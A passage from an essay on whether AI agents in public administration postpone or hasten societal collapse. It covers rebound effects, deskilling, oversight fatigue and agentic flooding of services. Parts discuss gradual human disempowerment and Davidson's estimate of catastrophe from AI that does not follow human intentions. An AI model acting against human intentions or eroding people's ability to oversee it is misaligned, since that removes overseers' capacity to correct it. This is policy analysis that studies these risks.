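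The office might still save a lot of money, because a few auditors cost less than a large department of clerks. But any estimate of its savings should subtract the cost of the auditors, the appeals and the people who set the targets.

### A subsidy, a revolution or a deferred cost

Tainter briefly considered computers in his 1988 book and thought microprocessors might be an exception to the falling returns he saw elsewhere. He accepted that better information technology lowers the cost of organisation, but added that "ultimately these too are subject to diminishing returns". In a March 2026 podcast interview, he was still arguing that most solutions are temporary, according to the summary of The Puck's *Complexity, Energy, and the Fragility of Modern Civilization* (2026).

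A temporary solution can still last a long time. In the hypothetical society described earlier, C units of complexity bring a benefit of 10√C. If AI lowers the cost of each unit from 1 to k, the net benefit becomes 10√C − kC, which peaks when C is 25/k² and falls to zero when C is 100/k².

| Cost per unit (k) | Complexity at the peak | Net benefit at the peak | Complexity at which net benefit is zero | Net benefit at C = 81 |
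|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 35 | 29 | 138 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 50 |

The middle row is more realistic than the last. If paperwork makes up 30% of the cost of complexity and AI halves it, the total cost falls by only 15%, because the society still has to pay for its soldiers, nurses and canals. That could still be enough to prevent a disaster. At a complexity of 81, the society used to have 9 left over, too little to repel an invasion that cost 15. With AI it has 21 left over, which is enough. But returns to complexity still diminish, and if complexity grows to 138, the society has no reserves left. This makes rebound a serious worry for the optimists.

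AI only partly resembles the subsidies Tainter had in mind, such as conquered land and fossil fuel, because it consumes energy rather than supplying it. It does provide labour that a society doesn't have to house, feed or train from childhood. Like a Roman province, it still has running costs after the first gains.

AI would start a revolution like that of Watt's steam engine if it lowered its own costs, as the engine did by making coal cheaper. It would do this by helping to invent better chips, cheaper power stations and more capable AI. Consult and STARA instead make existing tasks cheaper, which is valuable but can happen only once for each task. Progress in mathematics and software is more promising because AI research depends on both.

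AI could also postpone costs. An office that dismisses its experienced clerks saves their salaries at once, but its accounts won't show what it would cost to train replacements if the agents stopped working.

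## The case that reliance on AI agents makes societies fragile

Experienced clerks protect an office when its AI agents fail. Pessimists about delegation expect organisations to gradually give up this protection through individually sensible decisions, until a failure that people could once have handled does lasting damage.

### From a sensible saving to a dangerous dependence

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how reliance on AI could lead to fragility, drawing mostly on research about software development. AI produces work that looks convincing, so managers assume it has also replaced the skill behind the work. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside suppliers. Experienced staff leave and take their unwritten knowledge with them, and beginners have fewer places to learn. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Rohde combines other people's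 findings and doesn't measure how often the whole sequence occurs.

For a public agency, the argument has five steps. First, each decision to hand a task to AI makes sense on its own. Second, the agency cuts staff, training and human-readable records. Third, its work changes until only AI can do it. Fourth, nobody can check or repair the system any more. Fifth, the system fails, and no one can take over.

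Handing work to an agent makes sense to a manager if the agent is cheaper and does about as well on whatever the manager measures. The danger comes from many managers making the same choice. Suppose twenty regional tax offices each have ten people who can assess a complicated return by hand. One office can safely let its ten go, because it could borrow staff from the other nineteen in an emergency. If all twenty do the same, no office has anyone to lend. Managers can also misjudge the savings. Rohde cites a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but an office still shouldn't rely on its staff's impressions of how much time they save.

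The cuts follow only if the agency uses its savings to shrink instead of improving its service. It can shrink without dismissing anyone. In an office of 60 officers with 30-year careers, about two retire each year. If the office stops hiring, it will have about 40 officers after ten years and about 20 after twenty, all within a decade of retirement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that people and firms may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, before it can. The loss of readable records is less certain, because an agent can log its reasons more fully than a busy clerk would. The logs would be useless in an emergency only if people couldn't follow them or there were too many to read.

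For reliance on agents to make a society fragile, the workload must also grow beyond what the remaining staff could handle. Suppose 100 officers used to decide 100,000 cases a year. Agents take over, the caseload grows to 500,000, and 20 officers remain. If the agents stopped, those officers could decide 20,000 cases a year at their old pace, or 4% of the total, even if they had kept all their skills. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that laws written and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for people to deal with unaided. Whether caseloads and rules grow like this depends on how strong rebound is.

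The claim that nobody could check or repair the system is harder to accept, because AI can help. A model that can explain a pension program from 1979 could probably explain a newer one, and an agency could ask a rival company's model to examine its usual supplier's work. The agency would be stuck only if the other models were also unavailable or shared the same flaw, or if none of its staff could tell a good repair from a bad one.

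Even then, a failure does serious harm only if it lasts longer than people can go without the service. A pension office could repeat last month's payments for a while, though this wouldn't help people who had just retired. The futurist Jamais Cascio (2026) argues that resilience depends on knowing how a system might fail and on having a backup, and that current AI tools undermine both. He thinks better kinds of AI could strengthen them.

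As an invented example, suppose each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The whole sequence has a 17% chance of happening in any one agency, so a country with 50 essential agencies should expect it in about eight of them. The pessimists could therefore have good reason to worry about the country even if most agencies never go through all five steps.

Canada has tried something similar without AI. In 2009, its government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government wanted to cut costs, and it also centralised pay services for nearly half of these bodies, which had previously processed their own. Executives cancelled a pilot that would have assessed whether the new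 system, Phoenix, was ready. After its launch, Phoenix failed to pay tens of thousands of people correctly and on time, and it was less efficient and more costly than the old system. Workers were still living with the consequences ten years after the launch, according to *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by PSAC, a union of federal employees.

Canada's border agency had a better way out when its new C$800 million system for collecting duties proved faulty, because officers could still use the old one. Smith (2026), in *Canada’s new $800M customs tool is so glitchy*, reports that two years after the launch, border officers were losing 92,000 hours a year to manual workarounds. That is roughly the work of 50 full-time employees.

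Phoenix shows how much trouble a government can cause itself by replacing a working system with an untested one. It is weaker evidence about the slow loss of skill, because it failed at the start and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada blamed "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Neither case brought a society close to collapse.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

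Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago in chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the hardest job, stepping in when something unusual goes wrong, but lose the everyday practice that would prepare them for it.

Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has spent years watching a machine run a plant may control it like a beginner again. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to respond to an alarm may not have that long.

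Watching the machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also odd to expect the operator to judge whether each decision is right.

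*AI and the ironies of automation* applies these ideas to office work that AI agents do under a human monitor. If an agent gets one tax assessment in 500 wrong, the officer who approves 400 a day sees four errors a week. If it improves to one in 10,000, she sees one every five weeks and will find it much harder to stay alert. Taxpayers are still better off on an ordinary day, because even if she used to catch half the errors and now catches none, 90% fewer get through. But if a faulty update one day makes the agent get hundreds of cases wrong, she may approve them as usual.

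Office work usually allows more time to respond than a chemical plant does, because an officer can usually take a day to read a file. But its failures can be harder to see. Bainbridge warned that automatic systems can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control, and wanted them to fail obviously instead. For example, a benefits agent that filled gaps in its data with estimates might conceal a broken link to the tax records for months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* notes that AI models handle some rare kinds of case badly and may give no sign when they meet one.

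Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could be true of AI in government. The experts who checked Consult's sorting of consultation replies presumably knew how to sort them without it. A successful trial with such people is weak evidence of how well an office would work twenty years later, when nobody there has ever done the job by hand.

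She suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. She also noted that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, since they get the least practice.

Having people do some cases by hand would reduce the savings from automation only partly. Suppose agents cut an office's labour from 100 units to 20. If people still did a tenth of the cases by hand, those would take 10 units and the rest would take 18, so the office would save 72 units instead of 80. This would keep some people in practice, but far too few to handle the full caseload.

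### Losing influence

Even if officials kept all their skills, the public could lose influence over what governments and companies do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve the public fairly well partly because they depend on it. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers and customers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases.

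If AI does most of the work, that influence shrinks. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's earnings. If it governs so badly that people earn 10% less, it loses 8% of its revenue. If it got only 10% from earnings and the rest from the profits of AI companies, it would lose only 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and can give less attention to their citizens.

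Competition makes it hard for companies and governments to limit their reliance on AI. A company that keeps people closely involved in its decisions may be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and it has to follow rules on wages and safety that don't apply to AI. Governments fear falling behind other countries, particularly in military power. Attempts to help can also create new dependence. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for money while the state relied less on them.

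In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off but have little say over the economy or the law. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. The paper proposes ways to measure and slow this loss of influence but concludes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working but still vote. Voting can therefore protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. No country has tested whether it would still protect them if the state needed almost nobody's labour.

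A society can lose competence and influence separately. A town's staff might forget how to run the payroll by hand while its voters could still change the pay rules or replace the supplier. Elsewhere, officials might practise every task each month and be ready to take over within an hour, while a government funded by AI profits ignored its citizens. Regular practice preserves competence but doesn't protect influence, which depends on votes, ownership and law. Both losses could happen even if every agent did exactly what its office asked. Losing competence can also make it easier to lose influence, because officials can't threaten to stop doing work they no longer know how to do.

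A loss of human influence wouldn't count as collapse, and it might make collapse less likely. Tainter thought the western Roman Empire weakened partly because peasants left their land and stopped caring whether the state survived. A government that ran on AI could withstand such indifference. Kulveit and colleagues point out that regimes which failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell, and fear that AI could let such regimes survive. The resulting society might be very stable and much worse to live in, which is closer to Kemp's worry about domination than to Tainter's worry about the cost of complexity.

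### Who would keep power, and who would resist

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that some people would remain powerful because they would own the companies and the computers. If nobody earned wages, income would go to these owners, and their AI systems could invest it for them. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even after developers have learned to make AI follow human intentions, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't follow those intentions.

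This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does little to reassure people who own no shares. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and people can keep formal power without having real control. British tax officials collect money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which suggests that rulers notice when someone is taking it from them.

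Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In a related criticism, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback loops that make the danger worse. In practice, people who feel threatened by a technology often organise against it, and governments change course.

That resistance could itself be dangerous. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI and compares the power of expectations to a bank run, in which a rumour can ruin a sound bank. If a frightened government suddenly banned agents from its tax offices, it would cause the failure that pessimists fear, even if the agents had been working perfectly.

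### Power grids and the time to adapt

Hardly anyone who uses electricity could restart a power station, yet industrial societies have depended on such systems for more than a century. Markets and bureaucracies also coordinate millions of people in ways that no single person fully understands. If ordinary people's ignorance of these systems were enough to cause collapse, industrial societies should have collapsed long ago.

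But a few people do understand the grid. Bainbridge quotes an observation that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. Preserving this knowledge may not take many people. If a country needed 5,000 grid engineers with 40-year careers, it would have to train only 125 a year.

A government could keep a similar group of experts in administration, but they could do less in an emergency. A small team of engineers can restart a grid that then serves millions, whereas a tax officer has to decide cases one at a time. The experts could repair the agency's system but couldn't do its work in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder thinking to people. AI might replace the experts too, including those who keep the grid running.

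Researchers disagree about how quickly this could happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of change.

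Slow adoption gives an agency time to test a system, keep its old one running and learn from other agencies' mistakes. But Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform, and they don't promise that institutions will use this time well. They call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

More time helps most against a rushed launch like that of Phoenix and does less to prevent a slow decline. The office that stopped hiring would take thirty years to lose its last experienced officer, and for most of those years its results might look better than ever. It could start hiring again at any point, but only if someone was tracking how many people could still do the work.

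## Does cheaper administration reduce the burden or add to it?

Whether AI agents postpone collapse or make societies more fragile depends on what people do once administration is cheaper. An office that keeps the same rules and number of cases will save money, and could still do much of the work without agents in an emergency. If its rules and cases multiply, it may save nothing and depend more on its agents every year.

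### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they were worth installing in more mines and mills. When rebound is strong enough to increase total use, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

Suppose a council pays £10 to process each of 1,000 comments on planning applications, or £10,000 in total. Agents cut the cost to £5 per comment, so the council expects to save £5,000. If cheaper processing leads to 1,400 comments, the council spends £7,000 and loses £2,000 of the expected saving, a rebound of 40%. With 2,000 comments, the rebound is 100% and the council saves nothing. With 3,000, it spends £15,000, which is £5,000 more than before.

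The same thing can happen to a whole society. In the earlier example based on Tainter's theory, a society whose benefit from complexity C is 10√C does best at a complexity of 25, where it spends 25 and has 25 left over. If AI halves the spending needed per unit to 0.5 and the society changes nothing else, it spends only 12.5. But its best level of complexity rises to 100, where it spends 50.

Spending has doubled, but so has the net benefit, from 25 to 50. This society can withstand a bigger war or a worse harvest than before, so rebound isn't always harmful. But if the agents stop working and the unit cost returns to 1, the society has nothing left over at a complexity of 100. Had it stayed at 25, it would still have a net benefit of 25.

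The shape of the benefit curve determines whether spending rises at all. Each doubling of complexity adds the same benefit if the curve is logarithmic, but if the curve levels off, the benefit approaches a ceiling, here 122.

| Benefit | Best complexity at unit cost 1 | Best complexity at unit cost 0.5 | Spending before | Spending after | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√C | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 300% |
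| 25 ln C | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 122(1 − e^(−C/10)) | 25 | 32 | 25 | 16 | 28% |

Paying pensions probably resembles the last row, because each pensioner needs only one pension, however little it costs to process. But the number of legal disputes and planning objections has no obvious limit.

Complexity often burdens people other than those who add it, but all three rows assume that whoever adds it also bears the burden. Suppose a complaint takes a resident three hours to write and a council officer two hours to answer. If AI cuts the writing to five minutes, the resident has far less reason to hold back, but the officer still needs two hours to answer. Complaints can then grow well past the point where their benefits justify the combined burden on residents and officers.

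### What earlier computers did

Hospitals are a good place to look for savings from computers because they handle a lot of paperwork and keep detailed accounts. Himmelstein, Wright and Woolhandler (2010), in *Hospital Computing and the Costs and Quality of Care*, compared about 4,000 American hospitals between 2003 and 2007. The more computerised hospitals did not have lower administrative costs, and hospitals that computerised faster saw those costs rise faster. Hospitals that were already becoming more complicated may have bought more computers, so the study can't prove that computers raised costs, but its findings are hard to reconcile with large savings.

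*Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen, describes how cash machines helped reduce the staff of a typical American city bank branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. Together, these changes imply that the number of tellers fell by only about 7%, compared with 35% at a typical branch. Teller numbers did fall later, as customers moved online and banks closed many branches, so a rebound can last for decades and still end.

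Computers also increase demand by making services easier to reach. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33%, according to research cited in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). Many of those reports were presumably useful, but the city still had to make the repairs.

### Claims and complaints written by AI

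Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in requests that strains a government service. A surge can mean more requests, longer and more complicated ones, or both. They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries and found 84 likely cases. In 58 of them, government officials said AI was involved. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and blamed this largely on AI-generated claims.

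In almost every case, people used a chatbot to write the text and handled the rest themselves. Agents that can also find the form, attach the documents and press for a reply could therefore push the numbers much higher.

The 84 cases don't show how common flooding is, because Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that an official or another credible source had already linked to AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the services they considered met this standard. Some of the surges also began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI can't have started them.

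British figures have the same weakness. Freedman (2026) reports in *Drowning in slop* that employment tribunal claims rose by 39% in the year to March, and that tribunals are now listing hearings for 2029. Сизов (2026) writes in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* that complaints to the housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. But in 2023 the government ran a campaign telling social tenants how to complain, so it is hard to know how much of the rise chatbots caused.

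The length of requests and complaints may be a bigger problem than their number. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. But an association of local government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest it knows of runs to about 200 pages. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian. Some complaints cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, and an official still has to work out whether they contain a real grievance.

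When a go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. The previous record was 800. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) repeats the track operator's boast that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 23 hours, so the operator must have either included time for logging and answering each submission or exaggerated. The submissions averaged 94 words, and a tool like Consult could have sorted them cheaply.

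Once everyone has the same tool, it may stop giving anyone an advantage. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan describes research by Cui, Dias and Ye on 5 million cover letters from a freelancing website. AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, but the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback became 51% weaker. Employers paid more attention to work history. Applicants still have to send a tailored letter, although employers now learn much less from it.

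Public bodies are responding with AI of their own. Wiltshire Council is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the UK government has introduced two AI tools to speed up planning applications. A resident might therefore use AI to expand a two-sentence complaint into ten pages, and a public body might use AI to reduce it to two sentences again, with a person checking that the summary left nothing out.

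Agencies can generate unnecessary text too. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) worries that they will use AI to write better-looking justifications for their decisions without improving the decisions.

Some of the new demand is good, though. Suppose a million people qualify for a benefit but only 600,000 claim it, because the rest find the form too difficult. If AI helps another 300,000 to apply, the office has 50% more work, but the benefit reaches more of the people Parliament meant it for. A fee would reduce the workload quickly, but it would also deter many of the people who most need the money. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most floods, either by discouraging requests or by increasing capacity. Governments may choose to discourage requests because that is much faster.

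### The STOC 2027 conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a useful case because its organisers published both their reasons for adding rules and the list of papers they received.

STOC had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without new rules. The public list had 1,665 at the start of November. For a committee of 99, that raises the load from about 8 papers per member to about 17, or more if several people read each paper.

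Some of the extra papers have value. The committee complains that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, so they can't answer questions at the conference. If more of these problems are now being solved, the benefit of research has risen along with the effort needed to judge it.

The committee introduced five policies. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, which reverses a 2023 move to anonymity. All submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can give them to AI models without breaching confidentiality. An author must record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining each paper. Everyone may use AI, but authors and reviewers should disclose how they used it. Authors who need an exception can write to the committee's chair, which adds to the chair's work.

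If every author complied, the talks would total 555 to 833 hours. If each took a day to prepare and record, authors would spend about seven person-years on them. But reviewers don't have to watch the talks, and according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The talks therefore move work from reviewers to authors, which is sensible when authors are causing the surge. This is close to Tainter's suggestion of connecting costs with benefits. Explaining a proof is fairly easy for someone who understands it but may be hard for someone who just got it from a chatbot. However, Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a blog post, warns that the talks could put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage, and that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisors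 publish a lot.

Requiring authors to disclose AI use in their papers is harder to justify. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what anyone should do with the information, since authors are responsible for their papers anyway. A small rule like this tends to survive even without a clear use, because each disclosure takes only a minute to write.

It isn't clear whether the rules limited submissions. Submissions to STOC more than doubled, while those to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. STOC might have grown more without the rules. The list also dates from before the deadline for the talks, after which any paper without a talk counts as withdrawn.

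AI could also reduce the work of reviewing, but the best experiment so far is discouraging. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited help from it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that allowing AI had almost no effect on decisions but made reviews 5.5–7% longer. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, so the experiment may understate AI's effects.

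AI feedback before submission looks more useful. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 35.4% of ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey said the tool found gaps that took over an hour to fix. Fixing these gaps adds to the work of writing a paper but improves the result.

The pressure has also spread to hiring. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, discusses a proposal that universities consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards, and notes that many reference letters now seem to be AI-generated too. A limit of three is simpler than most of STOC's rules and doesn't require anyone to watch a video. It also removes much of the reward for writing a fourth mediocre paper.

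STOC can also reverse its policies more easily than most governments can. Its committee calls them experiments and can drop any failed policy before the next conference, whereas a court may keep a new filing requirement for fifty years.

### The energy and hardware behind an agent

Tainter measures the burden of complexity partly in energy, and agents can increase that burden even when they save money. A clerk replaced by an agent still eats, heats a home and drives to another job. Society can use the clerk's labour elsewhere, but it must also supply the agent's electricity. Total energy consumption rises unless the clerk's new work saves energy.

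The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and projects that they will use about 945 by 2030. Administration accounts for only part of AI's share of this electricity, so running government offices on agents is unlikely to exhaust a country's energy, though a new data centre could still strain a local grid.

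Hardware matters more to Tainter's argument than electricity. In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) apply his theory to computing, noting that digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. A tax office that used agents might have fewer staff and simpler procedures, but it would depend on mines, chip factories and shipping routes on several continents. Much of its complexity would have moved into these supply chains, which don't appear in its budget.

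Girard and colleagues also argue that computing and social complexity increase each other, and that "ratchet effects" make the process hard to reverse. Once a tax authority requires online returns, for example, a small business can't easily give up its computer. This is plausible, but their literature review is poor evidence for it, because they want societies to use less digital technology and they excluded articles that took economic growth for granted.

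### Where a saving might last

A lasting net reduction would mean that, several years after adopting AI, an organisation and the people it serves together spend less on administration than before. Convincing examples are scarce because most of the relevant tools are too new and trials usually measure only the time saved on one task. San Francisco's repeal of unwanted reports comes closest, because the work of writing them can't return unless the city requires them again.

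Tom Loosemore, a former deputy director of Britain's Government Digital Service, suggests applying the same idea to benefits. Most British public services wait for people to make a claim, and treat the effort of writing one as a rough sign of sincerity and need. In *The end to governing in prose*, Loosemore (2026) argues that AI has made that effort an unreliable sign. He wants the state, with people's consent, to use what it already knows about them to offer them benefits, and to ask them to correct any mistakes. The state pension already works largely this way.

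Suppose a million people a year claim a benefit, and the office starts sending them offers so that they no longer have to claim. If a fifth reply with corrections, the office would handle 200,000 replies instead of a million claims. The saving would come mainly from abolishing the claim, and AI would help but wouldn't be essential. The office would still need reliable links to tax and housing records, and someone missing from those records might never get an offer.

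Loosemore accepts that such a system needs rules a machine can apply, which leaves less room for judgment. That loss is small for a pension based on age and contributions, but it would be much more serious for a disability benefit, where two people with the same diagnosis may need very different amounts of help. Those claimants would still have to describe their lives in their own words, and an official would still have to decide whether to believe them.

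## Do people lose the skills they hand over, and can they relearn them?

When an agent can't judge a disability claim, an official who knows how has to do it. An office that delegates most of its claims could run short of such officials, because experienced ones get out of practice and new ones never learn the work. How much this matters depends on how quickly people could relearn the work. Most of the research comes from hospitals, classrooms and programming, so applying it to a benefits office takes some care.

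### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop.

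This is still weak evidence of lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticisms, adds that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

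With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection, so either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

The doctors were hardly out of practice, either. They did 47% of the later examinations without AI, which was only 18% fewer unaided examinations than before. If AI did cause the drop in adenoma detection, it probably made them less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. An inattentive doctor might recover much faster than one who had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma.

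A newer trial comes closer to measuring recovery. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

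The margin of error is wide, though. The experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more growths, which suggests they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, but their trial is equally consistent with no loss having occurred. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

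### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. The psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator and found that they could still handle the controls fairly well, but had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally did for them. If that pattern holds elsewhere, administrative skills would be especially vulnerable, because administration consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

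The specific numbers are less well supported than the general pattern. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness after long use of the autopilot, but the paper it cites for this figure is about what pilots think about while using automation. It also cites a paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that pilots keep their manual skills, although that paper's title includes the claim that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills".

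Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm, which is the case most like a government office. Its staff had relied for years on software that automated the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. After the firm withdrew the software, the staff struggled to do the work themselves. We can't judge from one firm how common this is, and some of the trouble may have come from changing systems. But the case shows that people can be responsible for a task for years without noticing that they can no longer do it.

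*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. It also describes giving people back the practice they lost as a remedy that is simple in principle. Both points assume that someone tests people's skills, but an office that hands its work to AI agents may test only the software.

### Learning with AI at hand

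The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, described by Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another used a tutor version with guidance from teachers that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only the usual materials, such as textbooks.

During practice, the chatbot group solved 48% more problems than the textbook group, and the tutor group solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later test without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group did about as well. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) concludes that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor prevented most of the harm,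 but the extra problems students solved with it didn't improve their test scores. A manager who judged trainees by their output with AI could easily overestimate what they had learned.

These students learned less than they would have otherwise, rather than losing a skill they already had. In the long run, reduced learning matters more to an office than lost skill, because every experienced official eventually retires.

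Something similar happens to adults at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but they were not significantly faster. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. One of the researchers works there, and the other did the study as a fellow. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need for checking an agent's work.

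How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
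| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

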